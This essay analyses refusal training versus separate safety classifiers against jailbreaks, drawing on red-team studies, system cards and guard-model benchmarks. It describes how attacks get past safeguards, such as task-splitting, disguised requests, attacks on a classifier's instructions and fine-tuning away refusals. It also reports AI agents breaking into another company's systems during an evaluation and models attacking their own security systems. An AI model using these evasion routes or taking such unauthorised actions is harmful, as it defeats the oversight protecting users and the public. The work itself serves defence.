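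The researchers fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse jailbreaks, using 3,725 examples that covered many kinds of harm. All three resisted 321 known bomb-making jailbreaks and an automated attack that produced similar prompts. But an indirect request that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded in 10%, 50% and 60% of responses from the three versions. These rates are rough because they graded only ten responses from each version. A different automated attack succeeded 97% of the time against one version, 51% against another and never against the third. The training therefore worked well on attacks like those it had covered and much less reliably on others, as Sharma and colleagues also found.

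The classifiers weren't reliable either, as each of the six failed against at least one attack. The researchers' own classifier, which had GPT-4o reason through a checklist, handled four kinds of attack well. It missed only one of the 321 known jailbreaks, but that jailbreak worked consistently, and the classifier had no threshold the researchers could lower to catch it.

The study scored the two approaches differently, so its results don't show which did better. It counted a model as breached if any attack succeeded, and a classifier as breached if catching every successful attack would have meant refusing more than 5% of ordinary requests. A model that failed once in thousands of attempts and a classifier that was useless against one attack would both count as breached.

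The most informative result comes from GPT-4o, which was tested as both a chat model and an output classifier. As a chat model, it gave dangerous answers to the hand-written request in all ten responses. As a classifier with no extra training, it caught every dangerous answer to that request while refusing only 0.24% of ordinary requests. GPT-4o could therefore recognise dangerous answers even though it didn't refuse to write them as a chat model. But the classifier was vulnerable to a different attack, aimed at its own instructions, which defeated it completely.

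### Refusal in larger models

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and people who expect training to make classifiers unnecessary can argue that refusal will improve as models grow. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gives some of the best evidence for this. The study covers twelve models with up to 671 billion parameters. Each received 400 harmful requests, first as plain requests and then inside published jailbreak templates. Pal tested three sizes of model in each of two families:

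| Model | Attack success, plain request | Attack success, with jailbreak | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.0 |

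The last column shows how much the jailbreaks multiplied the odds of success. For the largest Qwen model, the success rate rose from 1.8% (odds of about 1 to 55) to 12.6% (about 1 to 7), so the odds grew about eightfold. Across all twelve models, the multiple ranged from 5.7 to 18.1. It was a little higher on average for small models, but that difference nearly disappeared when Pal allowed for plausible errors by the automated judge.

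The larger models failed less often on plain requests, but jailbreaks still multiplied their odds of failing several times. If a jailbreak always multiplies the odds by eight, a developer who wants at most 0.5% of jailbreaks to succeed needs a model that answers no more than about one plain harmful request in 1,600. Better training might achieve that, though no model in the study came close.

The size effect is less certain than the table suggests. The study was a hackathon project by one researcher. The models with 7 billion parameters or fewer ran locally in compressed form, while the larger ones ran on hosted services that may have had their own filters, so some apparent refusals by the large models could have come from a classifier. The models also used different settings for choosing words, and the Llama models came from two generations. The automated judge agreed least with a human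 checker on the models that failed most often. Even so, when Pal subtracted every incoherent reply from the successes, a wide gap between small and large models remained.

Size also doesn't reliably predict how well an individual model resists jailbreaks. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, answered 25.4% of them, compared with 41.0% for Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion. Pal cites two earlier studies that did not find larger models more robust. HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In a study of models distilled by DeepSeek, an optimised attack succeeded more often as size increased, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. Pal used fixed attack templates that were already public, so the larger models may be better at refusing familiar attacks without being much better at resisting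 an attacker who keeps adapting.

Newer training may matter more than size. Pal also cites a 2026 review which found that recent frontier models resist jailbreaks far better than older ones. But recent models still fail fairly often. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), systems gave unsafe responses to 3.65% of plain requests about indiscriminate weapons. With jailbreaks, the rate was between about 15% and 23% for every type of harm. The benchmark scores whole systems, so any classifiers in them would already have lowered these rates.

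### One model released with and without classifiers

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with additional classifiers on Fable. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, a commentary on the next release, describes that pair the same way. These releases come close to a natural experiment, because if the same attackers tried both versions, the difference in their success rates would show what the classifiers add.

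Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares performance with and without classifiers on cybersecurity tasks, but it measures capability, not attack success. On tasks such as developing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far higher than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected the cybersecurity tasks and passed them to that model. This shows that the classifiers work when nobody is trying to hide the task, but not how many disguised requests they would catch. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources.

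The system cards also provide little evidence that each new model refuses more reliably than the last. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well as Sonnet 4.6 on this kind of test, though it tended to raise concerns earlier in a conversation. These results depend partly on what a developer wants, since a company that trusts its classifiers may accept a few more bad answers from the model in return for fewer needless refusals.

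### Matching the training data

Sharma and colleagues show that adding classifiers to a safety-trained model can stop most of the jailbreaks that get past the model's own training. But their tests don't show that refusal training would have done worse with the same resources. The classifiers learned from data about chemical weapons, including many disguised examples, while the model apparently had only its general harmlessness training.

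Sharma and colleagues also tested three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier, with different prompts and no fine-tuning. All three were less robust than the fine-tuned classifiers, even though those were based on the smaller Haiku model. More training data also improved the fine-tuned classifiers. Some of the drop from 86% to 4.4% is therefore probably due to the specialised data, and a refusal-trained model might have benefited from it too.

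A fairer experiment would start with two copies of one pretrained model and one set of labelled examples. One copy would become a chat model trained to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. The other would become a classifier trained on the same examples, and would guard a chat model that had only ordinary safety training. A third system would combine the specially trained chat model with the classifier. A fourth would put the classifier in front of a helpful-only model, a combination that isn't among the four set-ups in the red-team test. If that system did just as well, refusal training would be redundant.

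The researchers would also have to match several things besides the training data:

| What to match | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Needless refusals | Either system can stop more attacks by refusing more harmless requests |
| Running cost | A classifier uses extra computation, which the chat model could instead spend on reasoning before it answers |
| Attackers' effort | Prompts written against one system may be a weak test of another |
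| Grading | The same people should judge the responses, without knowing which system produced them |

The rate of needless refusals is the hardest to match, because a refusal-trained model has no threshold to adjust. The researchers would have to train several versions with different proportions of harmful examples, as Wang, Hughes and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, and compare the classifier with the version that refused the same share of harmless requests.

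Attackers' effort can change the result even when the defence stays the same. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) added a guard model to Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 74% to 3%, but a second attack with about a thirtieth of the budget still succeeded in 19% of attempts. Cunningham and colleagues allowed for unequal effort by counting serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. They defined a serious vulnerability as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards.

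OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two versions of a model with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One was trained to refuse, and the other was trained with a focus on whether its response is safe. A similar experiment that replaced the second version with a classifier trained on the same data would compare refusal training with a classifier directly, but no such study appears to have been published. Comparisons between classifiers are also hard to interpret because, as *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) points out, published ones usually change the model, the data and the training method at once.

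### Catching the requests that the model would answer

The closest available evidence is Karne's (2026) *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, which measures how often classifiers catch the requests that a model would answer. Karne took 647 harmful requests and wrote each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions but only 12 of the blunt ones. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries.

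Karne then gave the same requests to four classifiers, with each threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts. One was gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons from a written policy. These are the shares of the indirect requests that they caught:

| Classifier | Requests Gemma refused | Requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
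| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

Only the second column matters, because catching a request that the model would have refused anyway adds no protection. Llama Guard 3 would have added almost none, while gpt-oss-safeguard would have stopped more than half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. All four classifiers read only the request, so an output or exchange classifier might have caught more.

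The classifiers shared the model's weakness of treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests written at every level of bluntness, the share of answered requests that it caught rose from 24% to 89%. The rewritten requests could also be used for refusal training. If Gemma learned to refuse the harmful ones and still answered the harmless ones, a classifier might have far fewer requests left to catch.

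## The case for a separate classifier, premise by premise

Even a developer who expects refusal training to keep improving might want to keep a separate classifier. Developers give their reasons piecemeal, in papers and system cards, but the reasons fit together into one argument:

1. Training teaches a chat model both to help and to refuse. Both aims share one set of weights, and a prompt can set one against the other. A classifier has only one aim.
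2. A classifier's errors differ from the guarded model's, so an attacker has to defeat both.
3. A developer can patch a classifier or move its threshold without retraining the guarded model.
4. A developer can offer the same weights to different users with different safeguards.

Conclusion: a developer whose model could help someone do serious harm should run a separate classifier, however well the model refuses.

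A probe counts as separate here because the developer can change it without changing the guarded model.

### Two aims in one set of weights

Suppose someone asks for a mustard gas recipe as part of a lesson on the First World War. Training has made the model likely to help with history lessons and unlikely to explain chemical weapons, and this request involves both. A classifier only has to score whether the exchange contains a recipe, not help with the lesson.

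Anthropic found signs of this conflict in the model it released in September 2026 as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its policy experts judged the model somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as a violent extremist if the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. In another test, the model refused to name a dose for injecting a drug, then gave specific details on injecting it more safely. That may be good advice for someone who is going to inject anyway, but Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counted many such answers as harmful.

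A developer's instructions can also change how often a model refuses. With no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat site, which includes safety instructions, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%. The added text cut harmful responses by a factor of about eleven without changing the model's weights. Since text alone can have this effect, a user's text can presumably reverse some of it.

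Better training might settle the conflict, though, and the best evidence for this is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI tested the models on jailbreak prompts without the classifiers it uses in production. These are the shares of attacks that each model refused:

| Type of harm | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biological, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
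| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The older model was bound to do badly on this test, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, and Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new robustness training, so the model's own refusals have become much better.

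It hasn't removed the conflict. In biology, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a broader comparison, OpenAI reports that Astra was safer and less prone to needless refusals, so the extra wrong refusals in biology may be avoidable. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity attacks, while the more expensive GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores may just reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of every kind.

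A refusal rate of 91.5% also leaves a persistent attacker with good odds. If each attack had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attacks would have about a 51% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and one harmful answer is far less than a universal jailbreak, but 8.5% is still a high failure rate for a model that can find unknown security flaws.

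The claim that a classifier has only one aim also needs qualification. It has to let harmless exchanges through, so it faces its own trade-off, but the developer settles that trade-off with a threshold that no prompt can change. A prompt can still change the classifier's score. When Wang, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o as a classifier, an attack on its instructions defeated it completely. A probe has no instructions to attack, although someone can still search for wording that lowers its score.

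The conflict between aims helps explain why refusals fail today, but it doesn't show that they always will. Of the four premises, this one is the most likely to stop being true as training improves.

### Errors that differ

The case for a second check doesn't depend on the model being bad at refusing. The share of attacks that get past both safeguards is

P(both fail) = P(model answers) × P(classifier misses | model answers)

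Suppose the model answers 10% of attacks and the classifier misses 5% of all attacks. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of attacks get past both. If the model answers every attack that the classifier misses, 5% get past both. The classifier helps in both cases, but ten times as many attacks get through in the second.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues examined how much different detectors' errors overlap. For each pair among the probe, the Haiku classifier and the smaller separate classifier, they computed the Spearman rank correlation of the scores on jailbreak attempts, which is 1 if both detectors rank the attempts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two separate classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

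They then combined each pair by taking a weighted average of the raw scores,

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

The probe and the Haiku classifier together had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison, well below that of either alone. Combining the two separate classifiers was only modestly better than using either one.

A simplified example shows why correlation matters so much here. Suppose that harmless exchanges get scores on a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that harmful exchanges get scores on the same curve centred on 4, and that the threshold flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Averaging two equally good detectors leaves both centres where they are but narrows the curves, because some of the errors cancel. If the errors have correlation ρ, the variance falls from 1 to (1 + ρ)/2. The developer can then lower the threshold without flagging more harmless exchanges:

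| Detectors | Correlation between errors | Harmful exchanges caught |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 82% |
| Two, averaged | 0.9 | 84% |
| Two, averaged | 0.5 | 94% |
| Two, averaged | 0 | 99.5% |

A second detector that makes different errors from the first catches most of what the first one misses, even if it is no more accurate, but one that makes nearly the same errors is hardly worth running.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the best α for each pair using the same attacks on which they scored it, which makes every pair look better than it is. This probably matters little for the winning pair, because equal weights did almost as well. A low rank correlation doesn't guarantee that two detectors make different errors, because they could rank the easy attacks differently and still miss the same hard ones. The result for the combined detectors is better evidence that their errors differ. Cunningham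 and colleagues found another sign of differing errors in their earlier study of classifiers that reuse the guarded model's computation. A first stage that used little compute, followed by a strong second stage, sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, even without averaging. The researchers think the first stage was screening out more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct flags.

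A more serious limitation is that these results only compare detectors with one another. The premise requires a detector to catch attacks that the guarded model fails to refuse, which the results don't measure. A probe could differ from a separate classifier because it shares more of the guarded model's errors. Mishra and colleagues found that the activation readings best at detecting harm also tracked the decision to refuse. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, with the stated aim of decorrelating them, but doesn't report whether this worked.

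Karne's figures allow a rough check of whether errors overlap in smaller models. Gemma answered 53% of the indirect harmful requests, and Qwen3Guard caught about 40% of the full set. If their errors were independent, 32% of the requests would have got past both. The actual figure was 39%, because Qwen3Guard did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. The overlap was small for gpt-oss-safeguard, the best classifier, with 24% of requests getting past both it and Gemma, compared with 22% if their errors were independent.

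Some attacks get past both a model's safety training and its classifiers for the same reason. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, sent it more than 6,500 requests. In ten sessions, the testers split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, so neither the model nor the classifiers received the overall goal. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four needed a second, weaker model for the critical steps. The safeguards blocked the requests that did state the goal. A second check on the same conversation can't do much about harm that isn't visible in it, so OpenAI and Anthropic also look for patterns outside single exchanges, such as repeated suspicious requests from one account.

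A cascade also weakens the premise. In Anthropic's production system, the Haiku classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe escalates. An attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough therefore has to get past only the probe and the model's own refusals. Cunningham and colleagues warned about this in 2025. Their later system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45, but still only for escalated exchanges.

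Even when an attacker gets past a classifier by disguising a request, the disguise can make the model's answer much worse. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 take GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, while using two kinds of disguise that had worked on Anthropic's older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. The gap between the two disguises suggests that someone could find one that lowers accuracy less.

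### Patching without retraining

The most direct alternative to a separate classifier is to train the guarded model itself, either to classify requests alongside its usual work or to resist jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues considered this and listed three drawbacks: possible side effects on the model's performance, less flexibility to patch the model, and more complexity in an already complex training process. They didn't measure any of these, but side effects at least are well documented. For instance, Chrabąszcz and colleagues' safety training lowered Mistral's exam scores.

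Suppose a developer learns that its safeguards are blocking questions about mustard allergies. If the classifier is blocking them, the developer can raise the threshold the same day, or retrain the classifier and test only that. If the model is refusing, the developer has to retrain it and then check the rest of its behavior, because the new training might have changed its coding ability or tone.

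Anthropic did something like this with Fable 5. It launched the model in June 2026 with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks narrowing the classifier. Anthropic says it rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research (research that could serve good or bad purposes). Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The case supports the premise, but the "patching" took several weeks, and we can't tell how much longer changing the model's refusals would have taken.

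Changing what happens after a flag can be much quicker. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi recounts that Anthropic had planned to respond to some requests about developing frontier AI models by secretly altering the prompt or steering the model's activations. After a strong negative reaction, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours and switched to a visible intervention in which an older model takes over.

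Developers can also patch a model by changing its instructions. Anthropic's system prompt made a large difference to Fable 5.1, and in Wang, Qin and colleagues' experiment, adding one guideline to the prompt stopped most of the automated attacks that had been working. This is a good objection, since editing a prompt is even easier than retraining a classifier. But the instructions work only if the guarded model follows them, and jailbreaks are designed to make it ignore them.

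The premise is also weaker for probes than for separate language models. OpenAI trains and tunes new activation classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Tsatsos's probes carried over from base models to fine-tuned versions of them, but a new model would need a new probe. A classifier that reads text can stay in place when the developer replaces the model it monitors.

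In principle, a developer could make all these changes by retraining the guarded model. Patching matters because, until a fix is in place, a known jailbreak keeps working or researchers can't get help with ordinary biology.

### One set of weights for different users

Anthropic's 2026 releases support the fourth premise. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which only vetted people and organisations can use, have the same weights. For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 has a cascade of a probe and a separate language model. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the cascade flags, as with Fable 5. Vetted users get more permissive safeguards, starting with the life sciences.

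The classifiers leave the model's abilities intact. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 has the same ability in its weights, but it performs like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. The public loses little outside the restricted areas. For the earlier pair, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 wherever the classifiers didn't trigger. Sharing weights also reduces testing, because Anthropic could assess the alignment of Mythos 5 and expect similar results for Fable 5.

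If Anthropic had instead trained the model never to write exploits, its vetted users would have needed a second set of weights or a model that behaves differently for different people. OpenAI has partly built the latter by training Astra with an additional, stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can turn on. In cybersecurity, OpenAI applies this boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, and Astra then refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally help with. Both settings use the same weights, and the stricter refusals don't require a classifier to read the exchange.

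This is a strong objection to the premise as an argument for classifiers, because it shows that a developer can vary the safeguards on one set of weights through training alone. But OpenAI can switch only between boundaries it has already trained, and the model has to keep to the chosen one under attack, which brings back the conflict between helping and refusing. OpenAI also uses a separate monitor to block some dual-use help to users outside its programmes for vetted people.

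Those programmes greatly change what Astra will do. Under Daybreak Blue, the access level for security work, Astra completed 92% of requests for demonstration exploits, up from 2.4%, and 76.9% of requests for authorised attack testing, up from 7.4%. It still fully completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced cybersecurity requests. These figures don't separate the effect of looser refusals from that of looser monitoring, so they show that different safeguards work on one model, but not that the classifiers are responsible for the change.

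Keeping the safeguards outside the weights has a possible downside. Vetted users still encounter any refusals the developer trained into the model, so a developer with good classifiers has a reason to train in fewer refusals. In longer conversations, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons when Anthropic tested it without the extra safeguards, and those safeguards helped make up the difference. Anthropic doesn't describe this as a deliberate trade, but such a regression is easier to accept when a second component can catch the failures.

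### The case against

A classifier may be less able to interpret text than the model it guards. Anthropic's production system protects Sonnet 4.5 with a classifier made from Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. If Sonnet can decode a disguised recipe that Haiku can't, the classifier may let it through. Reading the prompt as well as the response helps an exchange classifier detect some disguises, and a probe uses the guarded model's own computation. Anthropic argues that internal activations are also much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. A year earlier, however, researchers at the company had warned that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers to direct attack.

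Another complaint is that a classifier adds false refusals. If the guarded model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.5%, between 1% and 1.5% are refused or blocked in total, depending on how much the two overlap. The total can't fall below 1% unless the developer also makes the model less cautious. Some of these mistakes result from the policy itself. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but its classifiers block the same work on compiled programs, where attackers are more common. Anthropic acknowledges that this also blocks defenders who have only the compiled program, and that many users found the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 too broad.

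A false alarm does less harm when the request falls back to Opus 4.8 than when it is refused, because the user still gets an answer. The developer may also be able to make up for some of the false alarms by training the model to refuse less, as long as the classifier catches the harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

A classifier's most basic limit is that it protects only the copies of a model that someone runs it on. Anyone who downloads open weights or steals closed ones can leave it out, and so can the developer. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI evidently hadn't applied its production safeguards to that evaluation, but *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that, judging by later tests, they would have prevented the attack.

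OpenAI then built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The test measured unauthorised actions rather than responses to harmful user requests, so it provides little evidence about refusals. But it illustrates an advantage of training, because the effects of training stay with the weights wherever the model runs. OpenAI writes that its monitors for unauthorised behaviour can't replace good alignment, and that it wants future models never to trigger them.

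However, Zhao and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can undo a model's refusals. Someone who has the weights and wants the mustard gas recipe can therefore remove the refusals almost as surely as they can leave out the classifier. Training has a clearer advantage when someone runs the model without its usual safeguards but isn't deliberately removing protections.

### Needed or only convenient

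A separate classifier is necessary only if refusal training couldn't do the same job. The arguments from patching and from different safeguards show only that a classifier is convenient, because developers can also retrain a model, though more slowly, and OpenAI has shown that they can build more than one refusal boundary into the same weights. That convenience can matter a lot, since Anthropic's alternative with Fable 5 was to delay the release.

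The conflict between helping and refusing makes a second component necessary for now, at least for the most dangerous requests, but a few more improvements like Astra's could change that. The argument from differing errors should last longer, because as long as the model sometimes fails, a second check that makes different errors will catch some of those failures.

How much the second check has to catch depends on how much risk the developer will accept. Astra answered 8.5% of the cybersecurity attacks in OpenAI's test. To bring that down to 0.5%, a classifier would have to catch about 94% of the attacks that Astra answers. If training alone brought Astra to 0.5%, the developer could meet the same target without a classifier. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a developer with a strict enough target will need some second check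 for now.

That check could be a probe instead of another language model, as long as the probe caught enough of the attacks that the model answers. In Anthropic's comparison, using both a probe and a language model gave the best result. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag essentially all the harmful examples in its cybersecurity test set, but that result is for harmful examples in general, and the 94% would have to hold for the ones the model fails to refuse.

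## How classifier accuracy changes with model size

A developer whose classifier misses too many attacks could build it from a larger language model or train it on more labelled examples. If the classifier is a probe, its accuracy may also improve if the guarded model is larger, because the probe uses that model's activations. These changes have different effects, and the evidence for some is much better than for others, though people tend to discuss them all as "scale".

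### Larger separate classifiers

The best evidence on separate classifiers comes from a small experiment by Sharma and colleagues. They trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same settings and amount of training data for each. At a fixed false-positive rate, the true-positive rate rose consistently with model size.

Larger input classifiers also handled unfamiliar attacks better. Some test attacks used disguises from the training data, and others used disguises the researchers had kept out of it. The performance gap between the two was smaller for larger models. This may matter more than the overall improvement, because an attacker can choose a disguise the classifier hasn't seen.

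Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. Although the disguises were new to the input classifier, the responses they produced may have resembled those in the output classifier's training data. The unfamiliar set also seemed to contain more jailbreaks that garbled the guarded model's answers, which may have made those answers look more suspicious. So the experiment doesn't show whether a larger output classifier handles unfamiliar responses better.

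The experiment covers only one family of models and a fixed set of attacks, and settings that suit one model size may not suit another. But other comparisons from the same developer are consistent with its result. For example, Cunningham and colleagues trained separate classifiers to detect requests about biological weapons, and the larger also did better.

### Small guard models that beat larger ones

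Tests of released guard models can give the opposite result. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten of them the same 1,445 prompts, of which 935 were harmful. Three families came in two sizes. In IBM's Granite Guardian family, the model with 8 billion parameters was far more accurate than the one with 5 billion (81.0% against 55.5%), but it was also a later version. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma offer a closer comparison of sizes, and in both the smaller model was more accurate:

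| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 57.6% | 35.9% | 59.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 21.8% | 2.7% | 48.4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 44.9% | 5.7% | 62.4% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 32.2% | 4.1% | 54.7% |

Young concludes that safety classification may not benefit from size the way general language tasks do. For Llama Guard, the middle columns suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the smaller model caught more harmful prompts because it was much more likely to flag any prompt. It flagged more than a third of harmless prompts, about 13 times as many as the larger model.

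Flagging more prompts tends to raise accuracy on this test because nearly two-thirds of the prompts were harmful. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored 64.7% and beaten seven of the ten models. The larger Llama Guard would have been more accurate than the smaller one if fewer than about 48% of the prompts had been harmful. For the larger ShieldGemma, that threshold was about 11%, which is still far above the share of harmful prompts a chatbot is likely to receive.

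It would be better to compare the models at the same false-positive rate, but Young recorded their written verdicts, which have no threshold to adjust. A rough estimate is still possible. Suppose that each model's scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves of the same width, as in the earlier example with two detectors. The two rates in the table then determine how far apart the curves are, which in turn gives the share of harmful prompts that the model would catch at any other false-positive rate. At 5%, the estimates are:

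| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught at a 5% false-positive rate (estimated) |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 31% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 42% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 36% |

On this estimate, the larger Llama Guard is clearly the better classifier. The smaller ShieldGemma still does better than the larger one, but its lead shrinks from about 13 points to about 7.

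Prompt wording could account for the rest. Young tried seven prompt templates on five of the models, and the smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a much wider spread than the 7.7-point gap between the two ShieldGemma models. The larger ShieldGemma wasn't part of this test, so a different template might have helped it just as much. The smaller Llama Guard's accuracy varied by only 3.3 points.

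Another possible explanation is that the guard models had seen the test prompts in training. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but Young also wrote 145 new ones. Every model with separate results for the two sets did worse on the new prompts. For example, Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that smaller models may generalise better because they memorise less.

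Memorisation doesn't explain the results of the two ShieldGemma models. The smaller model scored higher overall, but its lead came entirely from the public prompts, where memorising should have helped the larger model. On the new prompts, the larger model scored 29.7% and the smaller one 27.6%, which is no real difference with so few prompts.

The falls in accuracy are also hard to interpret because 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, a much higher proportion than in the public collections. A model that rarely flags anything will score worse on such a set even if it is no worse at recognising harm. This explains nearly all of the larger Llama Guard's fall from 51.1% to 24.8%, since its results imply that it caught roughly a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard was worse at recognising harm in the new prompts, as it must have caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts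 but only around a third of the harmful new ones.

Even then, some of the new prompts may be mislabeled. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information). Young counts this as an attack phrased in professional language, but many developers would want their model to answer it.

This test gives little reason to think that increasing a classifier's size makes it worse. The Llama Guard result is probably due to thresholds, and the ShieldGemma result is small enough that the prompt format could explain it. But the test does show that the larger of two released models doesn't always protect better at default settings.

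### A guard model with 0.3 billion parameters

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a small classifier can be good. It describes a guard model with 0.3 billion parameters. Most guard models write their verdict one token at a time, as a chat model would. GLiGuard is an encoder, a network that reads the whole text at once and in both directions. Its input contains the text to judge and the possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The network produces a list of numbers for each label, and a small additional network turns that list into a score. GLiGuard can therefore judge in one pass whether a text is safe, which kind of harm it involves and whether it is a refusal.

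The developers compared it with six larger guard models, using five public test sets of prompts and four of responses. These are the average F1 scores:

| Guard model | Parameters | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 89.4 | 69.3 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6 | 75.9 |
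| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 |

GLiGuard is within 1.7 points of the best model on prompts and 1.4 on responses, while the largest model comes last on both. Zaratiana and colleagues suggest that data quality, training strategy and specialisation matter more than size. That is plausible for a comparison of released products, but the models also differ in training data, architecture and definition of harm, so we can't infer from the table how a larger GLiGuard trained on the same data would perform.

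The scores on prompts are close partly because some of the tests are easy. On two of the five tests, most of the models scored above 97, so a better model could score only slightly higher. On the other three, GLiGuard averaged 80.6 and the best model, NemoGuard, averaged 83.1. GLiGuard was trained on data from the same source as one of the five tests, which might have helped it, but leaving that test out widens its gap to the best model only from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

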